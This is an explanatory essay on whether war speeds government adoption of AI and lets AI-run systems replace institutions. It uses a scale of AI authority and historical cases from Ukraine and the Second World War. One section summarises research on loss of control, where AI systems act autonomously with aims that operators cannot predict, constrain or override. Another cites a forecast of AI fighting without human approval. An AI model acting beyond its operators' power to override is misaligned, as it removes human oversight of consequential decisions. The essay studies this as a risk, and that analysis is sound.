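# Would war speed the adoption of AI and replace traditional institutions with AI-run systems?

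## The three claims and how to test them

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI), software that does tasks that until recently needed human judgement, to answer citizens' questions, sort applications, search intelligence reports and suggest military targets. An official or officer still makes the decision in most of these uses. Some ministers, military educators and researchers expect this to change, and some of them expect war, or a comparable emergency, to change it quickly. In the fullest version of their view, a state fighting for survival adopts AI much faster than a state at peace, and AI-run systems then replace its ministries, parliaments, courts and military staffs.

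Parts of this view have defenders inside government. Valeriia Koval, Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, wrote in *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services* that wartime urgency "has swept away the old bureaucracy" and that a proactive, AI-powered government is taking its place. James Lacey, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, predicted in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI would entirely control military operations in conflicts beyond 2030, at least in the decisive early battles, and that any military that insisted on human approval or supervision of the fighting would lose.

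Other writers reach a similar conclusion without assuming a war. In *The Agentic State*, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) described a government built on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. They compared the change to the invention of the bureaucratic state in the 19th century and thought it "may well be inevitable". The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* forecasts that slow-moving governments will by default break up or shrink to a few core tasks.

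These writers make three different claims. The acceleration claim is that war or crisis makes states and firms adopt AI sooner or more widely than they otherwise would. The replacement claim is that this adoption ends with AI systems holding the powers that offices and elected bodies hold now. The inevitability claim is that no state can avoid this outcome. It is usually supported by the selection argument, which holds that competition removes the states that decline a useful technology. Critics of military AI sometimes accept a version of the inevitability claim too. For example, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders "will inevitably conclude" that AI should replace human operators.

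The acceleration claim can be true while the replacement claim is false. Suppose a tax office loses half its clerks to the army and buys an AI system to answer taxpayers' letters, ten years earlier than it would have without the war. The war has sped up adoption, but the head of the office still sets penalties, a court still hears appeals, and parliament still sets tax rates, so nobody's legal powers have changed.

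### A scale of authority

The tax office in this example is a traditional institution, meaning a body in which named people hold legal powers and answer for their use. Ministries, parliaments, courts and military staffs are other examples. In an AI-run system, software makes and carries out decisions without a person approving each one. Several arrangements fall between an office with no AI and one that AI has replaced, and they differ in how much authority the software has.

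1. The software informs. It shows a tax official that a declared income does not match the employer's records.
2. The software recommends. It proposes a penalty, and the official decides whether to impose one.
3. The software acts after a person approves each case. It prepares the penalty notice and sends it once the official confirms.
4. The software acts without case-by-case approval. It sends the notices itself, but officials can cancel a notice, change the rules or switch the system off.
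5. No person can overrule the software. The penalty stands, and no official, judge or minister can cancel it or stop the system.

A system counts as AI-run from step four, but only step five is full replacement. At step four people still have the final say, meaning both the legal and the practical power to overrule a decision or switch the system off. Legal power alone is not enough, because a minister may have the legal right to switch off a program but be unable to do so if the state can no longer pay its pensions without it.

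Steps three and four can also be hard to tell apart. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that in military command, fast-moving events could reduce human approval to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". Lacey, in his Small Wars Journal essay, repeats a report that Israel's Lavender system found targets so quickly early in the Gaza war that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on an attack. If the report is right, the system was formally at step three because a person approved each case, but 20 seconds leaves little time to check anything. We can't place such a system on the scale without knowing how long people look at each case and how often they refuse, and armies seldom publish either figure.

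On this scale, the proponents forecast less than their headlines suggest. Ilves and colleagues imagine back offices where agents decide most cases and pass only the unusual ones to people, which is step four. They also assume that the existing functions of public institutions will continue. According to Defense One's *Why Ukraine and Estonia are embracing government by AI* (2025), Luukas Ilves, the lead author, told technology experts in Tallinn that governments cannot yet hand an entire policy area to AI and that steering social policy would "require humans for a while". The services Koval lists for Ukraine's AI assistant are certificates and the payment of traffic fines.

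Lacey goes furthest. In his scenario, people decide whether to start a war, but the defences respond automatically if an enemy strikes first. Staff officers write the "commander's intent", a statement of aims and limits that might run to tens of thousands of pages, and the AI then fights without waiting for anyone. In practice, this amounts to step five while the battle lasts. Yet the military staff remains in his scenario, with more demanding work than before, and he wants a full professional force ready for the ground war that may follow. His whole forecast depends on AI that matches people at every cognitive task, or on a version specialised for war.

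### How war could speed adoption, and how it could slow it

Lack of time is the most obvious pressure. Modern battles produce more data than officers can read, and a commander who must act within minutes has a strong reason to trust software that has processed all of it. War also leaves offices short of staff. Andrew D'Anieri, in the Atlantic Council's *The West can learn from Ukraine’s AI future vision beyond the battlefield*, traced Ukraine's interest in AI for public services to a shortage of skilled people, many of whom had joined the defence effort. He thought the digital ministry might not have pushed its AI assistant as fast without the Russian invasion.

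Emergency law can lift rules that would delay a purchase or reorganisation in peacetime. Under martial law, Ukraine changed its rules on how public authorities organise themselves, report, hire and buy, and some of these measures made the administration less open, according to *Resilient Public Governance in Ukraine* by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states that studies public policy. Weaker reporting also makes the subject harder to study, because it hides what the state bought and how officials use it. Governments at war also borrow and spend on projects that a normal budget would postpone.

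Leaders may also believe that an early lead in AI will decide the war. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, told the Tallinn Digital Summit in October 2025 that Russia's war had proved that the side that integrates technology faster has the advantage, Defense One reported. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) gives an American version of this belief, that the speed of adoption may determine the outcome of the next conflict or deter it altogether. But rivals can face the same pressure in peacetime. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* attributes it to strategic competition, in which rival states' plans for AI-driven warfare push US forces to adopt faster.

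War can also slow adoption. Commanders may prefer equipment they already know, because a new system that fails in air defence gets people killed. The war effort competes with AI projects for engineers, money and ministers' attention. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which examined Ukraine up to June 2025, separated advice the government could follow during the war from advice that had to wait for reconstruction. It also found that many government AI projects, including those in peaceful countries, never get past the pilot stage, partly because of poor data and too little investment in skills. An enemy can attack the electricity supply, networks and data centres that AI needs. Koval describes a state that has to keep its digital services running through daily cyberattacks and blackouts.

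A shortage of staff gives a ministry a reason to want AI but also takes away the people who would install it. The outcome probably depends largely on what the state had built before the shortage. A ministry with digital records and its own engineers can use software to make up for missing staff, which is mostly impossible for one that still works on paper.

### States weakened by long wars

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examined several of these pressures in detail in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They studied wars that do not set great powers directly against each other, including civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's war against a smaller state. They focus on catastrophe, and the relevant part of their paper covers loss of control, in which AI systems act with substantial autonomy and pursue aims that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. As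 background to that risk, they describe how a state at war might come to hand over authority to AI systems.

They first argue that time pressure and scarcity favour quickly deploying capable systems in command, logistics and intelligence, with less care for whether the systems do what people intend. They assume that making a system safer delays it or reduces its performance. If making a system reliable takes months or makes it slower, a government that fears defeat more than malfunction will accept the less reliable system. But they acknowledge that safety might require little delay or loss of performance, and that leaders at war might become more wary of unpredictable software, since an error could bring military or political disaster. They are also unsure whether these wars add any pressure beyond what ordinary competition over AI would produce.

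Kempkey and colleagues next argue that a long war drains personnel, money and political attention from the administration, which makes AI an attractive way to fill administrative, intelligence, coordination and decision-making roles that people used to hold. This part of their argument bears most directly on the replacement claim. They think such a shift is most plausible in fragile states with prolonged conflicts. It could weaken oversight, because the software gains permissions while the offices that should supervise it lose staff. But they also recognize that governments might keep human approval and audits in place, and that AI might strengthen a weak administration by improving its records and reducing corruption. They think the outcome depends on whether AI mainly supports human oversight or replaces it. On the scale above, a weakened state could stop at step three or move past it.

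A further argument is that leaders who expect a decisive advantage from early deployment may build infrastructure around a system before anyone understands its faults, which makes the system expensive to remove later. The argument holds only if leaders believe that an early lead compounds and that they cannot reach an agreement with the other side after deployment. Some governments and armed groups adopt technology slowly whatever their leaders believe.

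The authors call the loss-of-control part the most speculative of their paper. For great-power war and terrorism, they broke the risk into factors and judged how each would move. They did not do this for loss of control because they thought the result would be falsely precise, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on how conflict affects it. The argument also depends on the warring parties getting hold of highly capable AI. That may be hard in the very states where the authors find the case strongest, because a government that cannot staff its ministries may also lack the power supply and technicians to run such systems. The paper gives a careful account of how replacement could happen but does not estimate how likely it is.

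### Four questions and a comparison

Evidence has to come from actual wars and crises, and the same four questions apply to each: what the state adopted, how much of that the war caused, who kept the final decision, and what remained afterwards. Adoption should be judged by the systems in use, since ministers at war have good reasons to announce more than they have. The scale of authority shows who kept the final decision. What remained afterwards matters because a government can delegate a great deal in an emergency and take it back within a few years.

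The second question is the hardest, because showing that a war caused a change requires an account of what would have happened without the war, and government use of AI was already growing fast in peacetime. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, up 105 per cent from 1,757 a year earlier. The health department, NASA and the veterans' department, none of which fights wars, were among the largest contributors, and the inventory predates the American war with Iran in 2026.

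Only 1,818 of the listed uses had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 2,133, which would reduce the rise to about 69 per cent. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether the growth came from better reporting or new uses, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." An earlier count follows a fixed group of 11 agencies, so additional agencies joining the count can't explain its growth. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the US government's audit office, GAO, found that these agencies' total uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Their uses of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, rose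 from 32 to 282.

So if a ministry doubles its use of AI in the second year of a war, that alone is weak evidence for the acceleration claim, because American civil agencies came close to that pace, or passed it, without a war. Fighting a war also doesn't guarantee change in the offices that support it. After the Iran campaign, Canter (2026) wrote in *Automating the Action Officer* that a visitor to the Pentagon would see no sign of a revolution in white-collar work.

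A fair test compares the ministry's wartime pace with its pace before the war, or with that of a similar state at peace, though good matches are scarce. Comparing Ukraine with Estonia, which is at peace and also wants citizens to deal with government mainly through AI, would probably understate the war's effect. Estonia has pursued digital modernisation aggressively since a Russian cyberattack took essential services offline in 2007, according to Defense One, and its prime minister now cites Russia's war on Ukraine as a reason to move faster.

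## American war research in the Second World War and the first computers

The American war effort of the 1940s is a useful test of the claim that war speeds the adoption of technology, because its results have had time to appear. Economists can trace the inventions it paid for into the 1970s, while nobody yet knows how much of Ukraine's wartime software will remain in use after the war. One of those American inventions was an early electronic computer, whose successors took over calculation and record-keeping in air defence and then in ordinary businesses.

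### How the research office worked

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. In June of that year, with France collapsing, a group of scientists led by the engineer Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt to put civilian researchers to work on weapons. Roosevelt agreed, and a year later, before the United States entered the war, he expanded the scheme into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which added medicine and paid for development as well as research. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) reconstruct how the office worked. They rely partly on accounts by people who had run it, and warn that some of these people had policy agendas.

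Bush's office contracted out its research. In the summer of 1940 its staff surveyed universities' equipment and researchers, and they used the list, nicknamed "the Bible", throughout the war. They cared more about speed than about cost or spreading the money evenly, so they preferred contractors that needed few new people, machines or buildings. Ten states received 90 per cent of the spending.

Ideas for weapons projects came from the office's own scientists, the armed services or an allied government. Civilian specialists in the relevant field turned each idea into a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on the proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. In medicine, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and panels of outside researchers gave each one a letter grade. A project could pass review within a week, and contractors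 almost always started work weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

The office used a new kind of contract, which named a problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. Many contracts ran for only about six months, with an informal understanding that they would be extended if the work went well. Several firms refused the first version because it let the government decide who would own their inventions. The office then allowed most firms to keep their patents in return for a free licence for military use.

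Getting a device from the laboratory to the front took as much organisation as the research itself. When a prototype was ready, a transition office looked for a manufacturer that could make enough units for a field test, which might mean one radar set or thousands of rockets. Scientists went into the field with the equipment because soldiers testing it alone often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 staff. Few factories could build radar, so manufacturers sent engineers to learn at the laboratory, and researchers followed the device through to production instead of just handing over a working model, as they had expected to do. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar.

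The office's annual budget rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million in its third. It spent about $536 million in all, and its contractors reported nearly 8,000 inventions. Much of this work relied on science from before the war. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. Bush preferred projects that could help to win the current war, so he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets. Some projects still produced results too late for the war. The office's malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and helped to produce chloroquine, which became a very important drug after 1945. During the fighting, the army relied on atabrine, a German drug from before the war.

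The armed forces kept their authority. In his original proposal, Bush promised to "aid and supplement, and not replace" the work of the War and Navy departments. Scientists could show that atabrine was safe and effective, but it was General Douglas MacArthur who in effect ordered its use. The government closed the office after the war, and its work went to the National Institutes of Health, the new Atomic Energy Commission, the armed services and other bodies. The government kept funding outside research and kept using several of the contract terms that Bush's staff had invented.

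### Penicillin from laboratory to pharmacy

Penicillin shows how much a war can shorten the time from discovery to mass supply. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed in September 1928 that a mould had cleared the bacteria around it on a laboratory dish. He published the result in 1929, but neither he nor several others could purify the substance. A team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began serious work on the problem in 1939, and in February 1941 they gave the drug to a policeman with a life-threatening infection. He recovered remarkably within days but died when the supply ran out, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*.

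Britain's chemical industry was fully occupied with war work, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States to find manufacturers. They arrived at an Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, on 14 July 1941, and work began the next day, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*. Within months, the laboratory's scientists found that adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, raised the yield tenfold. They also looked for a strain that would grow throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface of a liquid, and found the most productive one on a mouldy melon from a local market.

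Bush's office paid for little of this early work on natural penicillin. *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (Sampat, 2022) describes how its medical committee mainly persuaded firms to join and passed information between them. When Bush met representatives of four drug companies in October 1941, three would not commit to sharing results, and the fourth, Merck, worried that sharing would break competition law. They met again in December, ten days after Pearl Harbor. By then the companies knew about Peoria's results as well as the national emergency, and George Merck said that if his laboratory could confirm the yields, industry would make the drug.

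In March 1942 the United States had enough American penicillin to treat one patient, and doctors treated ten more by June. The War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, took charge of expanding output in 1943. It examined more than 175 companies, chose 21 and gave them priority for building materials. Pfizer opened the first large deep-tank plant in Brooklyn on 1 March 1944. According to Time's *Science* column, American plants were making 100 billion units a month by May, 250 times as much as a year earlier.

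Annual penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945, according to the American Chemical Society. At about a million units per patient, that was enough for roughly 21,000 treatments in 1943 and 6.8 million in 1945. Output kept growing in peacetime, and by 1949 it was almost 20 times the 1945 figure. The price of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents.

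The board controlled every dose of penicillin while it was scarce, and a Boston doctor, Chester Keefer, decided which civilians could have it. Those powers ended when supply caught up with demand, and pharmacies began ordinary sales on 15 March 1945. The American effort took three years and eight months, from Florey's arrival in Peoria to open sale.

Some of this would have happened without the war. Merck, Squibb and Lilly had done some research on penicillin before Florey arrived. But each firm had good reason to delay building a fermentation plant, because a cheap synthetic version might have made the plant worthless. Bush's office was itself paying for research on synthetic penicillin. That research failed during the war, but the possibility of success allegedly slowed investment in the plants. The government reduced the firms' risk by sharing information, supplying scarce materials and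 helping to fund construction. This probably saved years, but nobody can say how many.

### Three findings about war and productivity

One success can't show whether the war made the whole economy more inventive or efficient. Economists have looked for broader effects, and their results at first seem to conflict.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compares places that received war research contracts with places that did not, using data on every invention that Bush's office funded. The places with contracts developed clusters of technology firms, with more invention, more new high-tech businesses and more jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat think the clusters sustained their own growth, because researchers and firms benefit from working near others in the same field.

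Sampat gives figures from an earlier stage of the same research, which covered 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors. He and Gross compared patenting before and after the war in the fields that received the most war funding with patenting in fields that received little or none. They also compared American inventors with foreign ones, because a field such as radio might have grown quickly in any country. In the most heavily funded quarter of fields, American patenting rose 50 to 60 per cent above the comparison level, and the gap lasted for decades. The effects were smaller in fields that received less war money, as one would expect if the money was the cause.

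The medical committee's researchers seldom patented anything, so Gross and Sampat looked at scientific publications instead of patents in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*. They found that the medical programme had mixed results during the war but that the subjects it supported grew quickly afterwards. Decades later, research in subjects that had been new at the time was still about 60 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and research in established subjects was just under 20 per cent higher, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*.

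These studies are good evidence that war money changed what Americans invented and where, but weaker evidence of its effect on the total amount of invention. A field or city can pull ahead partly by attracting scientists who would have done useful work elsewhere, and a comparison between funded and unfunded places counts that as a gain. Bush's staff also deliberately chose the best-equipped institutions. Comparing the years before and after the war removes much of the bias from that choice, but some of the chosen places might have pulled ahead anyway, especially if they also received later military money.

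Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied factories instead of laboratories. Economists have long believed that wartime plants became more efficient as they built more aircraft. In an earlier summary, Ilzetzki pointed out that most of the evidence was only a correlation, which could also arise if the military gave its orders to the best plants. To separate the two explanations, he used changes in military strategy. When the armed forces needed more of one type of aircraft, orders rose at the plants that made it, regardless of how well those plants were run.

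He found that additional orders raised productivity, measured as the number of aircraft that a production line could make from given resources. In slides on an early version of the study, he estimated that productivity rose by 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in demand (Ilzetzki, 2021). Most of the gain came from plants that were already close to full capacity. They improved their production methods, gave work to outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism, while plants with spare capacity used more of it.

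The economic historian Alexander Field reached a much less favourable conclusion about manufacturing as a whole. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) found that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945. Wartime figures are hard to interpret because the products changed so much, so Field gives more weight to the comparison between 1941 and 1948, both years of peace or nearly so. Productivity fell by 1.4 per cent a year over that period, or about 9 per cent in total. His earlier study, *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (Field 2008), found that productivity in the whole private economy outside farming grew more slowly between 1941 and 1948 than before or after.

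Field's main explanation is that the war forced factories to switch suddenly to products they had little experience of making, and then to switch back. In his book *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, he also blames shortages caused by enemy action, such as the loss of natural rubber. He accepts that workers learned a great deal, but he wrote in later reflections on the book that most of what they learned applied only to the particular product they were making. The country stopped making many of those products around the time the war ended.

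All three findings can be true together. Imagine a car factory with a productivity of 100 that switches to bomber parts. Its productivity drops to 60 in the first year and rises to 80 by the third. A study of bomber production finds that productivity rose by a third, which is the kind of gain Ilzetzki measures. A study that starts before the switch finds that productivity fell by a fifth, as in Field's figures. When the factory returns to cars in 1945, its skill with bomber parts is worth very little. Meanwhile, an electronics laboratory set up with war money in another city may go on producing inventions for 30 years, and these would appear in Gross and Sampat's patent data.

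Scholars still disagree about how much the war contributed to America's long boom after 1945. Field thinks that most of the foundations were in place by 1941 and that the war played a minor part at best. His evidence is strongest for manufacturing up to 1948, but the benefits of research may arrive much later than that. His work still suggests that if a government adopts AI under the pressure of war, its staff may become very good at using a system built for emergency rules, then find most of that skill useless once those rules end.

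### From firing tables to airline seats

The computer took longer than penicillin to reach civilian users. Gunners needed tables showing how to aim at a given range in given conditions, and each table required calculating thousands of trajectories. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours for one trajectory. In June 1943 the US Army's Ordnance Department signed a contract with the University of Pennsylvania for an electronic machine that could do it in about 30 seconds. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert designed the machine, called the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, or ENIAC.

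The idea of electronic calculation was older than the contract. Physicists had built electronic counters in the 1930s, and John Atanasoff had worked on a small electronic calculator at Iowa State College since 1939. He gave it up for war work in 1942, shortly before the Army began funding ENIAC. That machine had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and cost nearly half a million dollars, a risk few peacetime buyers would have taken. ENIAC ran its first real calculation, for the design of the hydrogen bomb, in December 1945, three months after Japan's surrender, and the Army used it until 1955. It was at step one on the scale of authority, because officers and scientists decided what to do with the numbers it supplied.

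Eckert and Mauchly left the university in 1946 to start a company, and in 1951 they delivered their first commercial computer, UNIVAC, to the US Census Bureau. The bureau was unusually well prepared to use it, having counted the population with punched-card machines since 1890. UNIVAC tabulated the census faster, but the law still determined what the bureau counted and who was responsible for the results.

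The US government paid for the next large step in computing because it feared another war. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force asked scientists how to defend the country against bombers, and MIT designed a network called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Its first centre began work in 1958, and more than 20 covered North America by the early 1960s. Estimates of the cost range from about $8 billion to $12 billion in the prices of the time, many times what Bush's office had spent on all its research. The last centres closed in the early 1980s.

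Radar stations sent their readings to SAGE's computers over telephone lines. The computers combined the readings into a track for each aircraft, predicted where it would go and calculated a course for a fighter or missile to meet it. Operators sat at screens and used a light gun, a hand-held pointer, to select an aircraft and request information about it. They decided whether an unknown aircraft was friendly or hostile, and an officer chose which weapon to send. The computer could then send steering instructions directly to the fighter's autopilot, although the pilot could take back control.

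This places SAGE at step three for the decision to attack, because the software acted only after a person had approved the case. Some smaller tasks were more automated. The software updated tracks without an operator approving each update, so officers chose targets from a picture the machine had already assembled, and they had little means of checking it in the minutes available. How they would have behaved under the pressure of a real attack is unknown, since the Soviet bombers never came and SAGE faced only exercises and false alarms. The Air Force did keep its chain of command, and it trained thousands of people to run the system.

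IBM had built SAGE's computers and used that experience to sell a similar system to American Airlines. Clerks then kept bookings on paper cards, and a single reservation could take more than an hour to process. An IBM salesman and the airline's president met by chance on a flight in 1953 and discussed the problem. The system that followed, SABRE, connected booking clerks in many cities to two central computers. It cost roughly $40 million, began running in 1960, and handled all of the airline's bookings by 1964.

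American Airlines had wanted automation independently of military spending, and since 1946 it had used a simpler electrical device to count free seats. Military spending provided IBM with engineers who knew how to make a central computer answer many distant users at once, and with factories that had already built such machines.

| Project | Start | In use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin in the United States | Work begins in Peoria, July 1941 | Sale in pharmacies, March 1945 | 3 years 8 months |
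| ENIAC | Army contract, June 1943 | First calculation, December 1945 | 2 years 6 months |
| UNIVAC | Company founded, 1946 | Delivery to the Census Bureau, 1951 | 5 years |
| SAGE | Soviet atomic test, 1949 | First centre, 1958 | 9 years |
| SABRE | First conversation, 1953 | All of the airline's bookings, 1964 | 11 years |

Twenty-one years passed between the Army's contract for ENIAC and the airline's full use of SABRE. Part of the delay was technical, because the machines of the 1940s were too unreliable for a business that had to answer customers all day. The rest came from having to reorganise offices around a computer, which is typical of what economists call general-purpose technologies. Gross and Sampat noticed that, within Bush's programme, Army doctors could add penicillin to their existing practice fairly easily, while radar required a trained corps of operators and new tactics.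 An AI system that decides benefit claims or plans a battle is more like radar, since the office that receives it has to change its records, training and procedures before the system is much use.

Of all these systems, SABRE took over the most routine decisions. It confirmed or refused a seat without a manager approving each booking, which is step four on the scale. The airline's managers still set the fares, the timetable and the rules that the program followed. They replaced the program over the years, but after 1964 they could hardly have switched it off and gone back to paper cards.

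## Wartime administration in the 1940s: what lasted and what was undone

The research contracts and computers of the 1940s did little to change the legal powers of governments, but other wartime measures changed them directly. The US government began to take income tax out of wages before workers received them, and it set maximum prices for most of what people bought. Britain gave its residents numbers and identity cards. None of these measures involved software, but each gave the state a power it had lacked in peacetime. American employers still withhold income tax, but price control ended in 1947 and British identity cards in 1952.

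### Income tax taken from wages

Before the war, relatively few Americans, most of them well off, paid federal income tax. They filed a return each spring and paid tax on the previous year's income (Tax Notes, 2024). A 1942 law extended the tax to millions of working people. Many had never set money aside for a tax bill, and a worker who fell ill or joined the army could owe a year's tax with no wages to pay it from.

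Withholding dealt with this by making employers deduct the tax from each pay packet. According to Tax Notes, everyone in Congress and the Roosevelt administration agreed that the new tax needed withholding. The Senate Finance Committee's *Current Tax Payments of 1943* (1943) records that the three leading bills all set the deduction at 20 per cent of wages above the exemptions, starting on 1 July 1943.

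Politicians argued instead about the changeover to withholding. Suppose a worker owed $200 in tax for 1942 and would owe another $200 for 1943. If withholding simply began, he would have to pay both bills at about the same time. Beardsley Ruml, the treasurer of Macy's department store and chairman of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed skipping the 1942 tax. Congress cancelled 75 per cent of it, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Legislative History of the Current Tax Payment Act of 1943*, which would leave this worker owing $50 for 1942. The new system therefore came with a large and visible concession to taxpayers.

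The Act affected some 45 million people. It had no end date, and the Senate Finance Committee described its rules as covering "1943 and Subsequent Years". *What a History of Tax Withholding Tells Us* (Desai, 2014) treats it as a "superstatute", an ordinary law that becomes so entrenched that legislatures rarely undo it and courts interpret the constitution in light of it.

The war made tax withholding urgent, but the method was older. Employers had deducted Social Security contributions from wages since 1937. The government had also withheld income tax during the Civil War, and by 1865 withholding brought in nearly 40 per cent of the tax, according to Tax Notes. That system ended when Congress let the income tax lapse in 1872. After 1945 Congress kept a mass income tax and so still needed a way to collect it.

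### Price control

President Roosevelt created the Office of Price Administration (OPA) by executive order in August 1941, before the United States entered the war. Congress established it in law with the Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942. The office made March 1942 prices the legal maximum for goods ranging from cars to toilet tissue, according to DocsTeach's *Help Your OPA Fight Inflation*. It also controlled rents in areas with defence industries and rationed goods such as sugar, meat, tyres and petrol.

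This took a very large organisation. Time's *The New OPA* counted 48,500 paid employees and 50,000 volunteers, while La Crosse Public Library gives more than 60,000 full-time staff and about 5,500 local boards of volunteers. The historian Meg Jacobs, quoted in Legal History Blog (2008), wrote that the office had more regular contact with citizens than any other government agency, including the Post Office.

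The controls seem to have worked while they lasted. Consumer prices rose by only 12 per cent between May 1942 and January 1946, according to Elrod in *Full Employment Without Inflation*. The official figure may understate inflation because it excludes illegal sales, and the office's staff filed weekly reports on "black" and "brown" markets. Even so, Jacobs said in BackStory's *Where's the Beef?* that Americans ate more meat per person than before, with the largest increase among poorer families.

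Congress had granted these powers for limited periods, so they ended unless it voted to renew them. They lapsed at the end of June 1946. Food prices then rose 14 per cent in less than a month, according to Nuremberg Media's *US Congress Reinstates Office of Price Administration* (2021). Congress brought the controls back, but the new law required them to end by 30 June 1947. The meat industry had lobbied against price ceilings throughout the war, and a meat shortage in autumn 1946 turned many consumers against them too.

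President Truman freed meat prices in October 1946, and the Republicans won control of Congress in November. A few days later, he ended all wage controls and all price controls except those on sugar, rice and rents. In a statement held by the Truman Library (1946), he said the controls he was ending would now do more harm than good. *Decontrol in U.S.A* (1946), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, argued that Truman might have done the same even if the Democrats had won, because price control had been decaying since the end of the war or earlier.

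The office closed on 29 May 1947, and its remaining work went to other agencies, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. Rent control continued into the 1950s, and a later government could set up another price control office quickly. Price control returned during the Korean War under a law of September 1950, and the new agency had 14 regional offices and about 90 district offices, according to the National Archives. It closed in 1953. The Supreme Court had upheld the 1942 Act, and in the view of EBSCO, a reference publisher, this ended any hope that the courts would stop Congress from giving agencies such broad powers.

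### British identity cards

Britain first registered its population in 1915, to find out how many men could still join the army. The answer was 1,413,900 in England and Wales. Once officials had that figure, ministers lost interest and people mislaid their cards, as the historian Jon Agar recounts in *Identity cards in Britain*. Sylvanus Vivian, the civil servant who designed the second scheme, concluded that an identity card needed "parasitic vitality": people would look after it only if they needed it for something else. He therefore tied the card to food rationing, and from September 1939 anyone renewing a ration book had to show one. The register grew to about 40 million entries.

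The National Registration Act of 1939 gave the register three uses: national service, national security and rationing. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using it, for purposes including savings accounts, pension claims and routine police inquiries. Agar calls this "function creep", the gradual addition of small uses until the system does something quite different from what its designers announced.

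The Act would expire when the government declared, by Order in Council, that the emergency behind it was over, so ministers controlled when it ended. In October 1950 the government issued such an order for another wartime Act with an identical clause, but it kept the identity card, as Lord Reading complained in Parliament (Hansard, 1951). Aneurin Bevan, the health minister, had defended the register as useful for rationing, family allowances and the new National Health Service, among other things (Hansard, 1950).

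On 7 December 1950 a policeman, Harold Muckle, stopped Clarence Willcock, the 54-year-old manager of a dry-cleaning firm, as he drove through north London. Willcock refused to show his identity card. When Muckle gave him a form telling him to take the card to a police station, he threw the form on the pavement, according to The Independent. In court he argued that the emergency of 1939 had passed. The magistrates convicted him but gave him an absolute discharge, so he was not punished, according to the case summary *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*.

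He appealed and lost. Seven judges, an unusually large number, heard the case in June 1951 and held that the Act remained in force because no Order in Council had ended it. But the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the police for routinely demanding cards from motorists. He said that using wartime Acts in this way "tends to turn law-abiding subjects into lawbreakers". Within a week, London's police had orders to ask for cards only when absolutely necessary, according to Hansard.

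Goddard repeated his objection in the House of Lords that July. He said the government was keeping a temporary security law as a permanent administrative one, and that departments wanting such powers should ask Parliament for them. He added that the cards had done nothing to stop a wave of savings-bank fraud. Earlier in the same debate Lord Calverley, a Labour peer, had defended the cards, saying hardly anybody felt oppressed and only 61 people had faced prosecution for refusing to show one.

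The case also led civil servants to ask whether the register was worth its cost. They put its net cost at £800,000 a year and its value at £522,000 to £722,000, according to Agar. It survived for the moment because rebuilding it in another war would cost a further million pounds.

The Conservatives returned to power in October 1951 and withdrew the identity cards on 21 February 1952, expecting to save £500,000 and 1,500 staff, as Hansard (1952) records. The health service kept using the registration numbers, and by October its own central register was costing about £150,000 a year. Agar thinks the end of rationing would probably not have been enough to end the card, because its link with the health service could have replaced its link with food.

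### Why one measure stayed and two went

| Measure | Scale | Legal end date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax withholding, from July 1943 | About 45 million taxpayers | None | Still in use |
| US price control, from 1941 | Most consumer goods | Fixed dates, unless Congress renewed it | Closed in May 1947, revived for the Korean War |
| British identity cards, from September 1939 | About 40 million registrations | Whenever ministers declared the emergency over | Withdrawn in February 1952, numbers kept |

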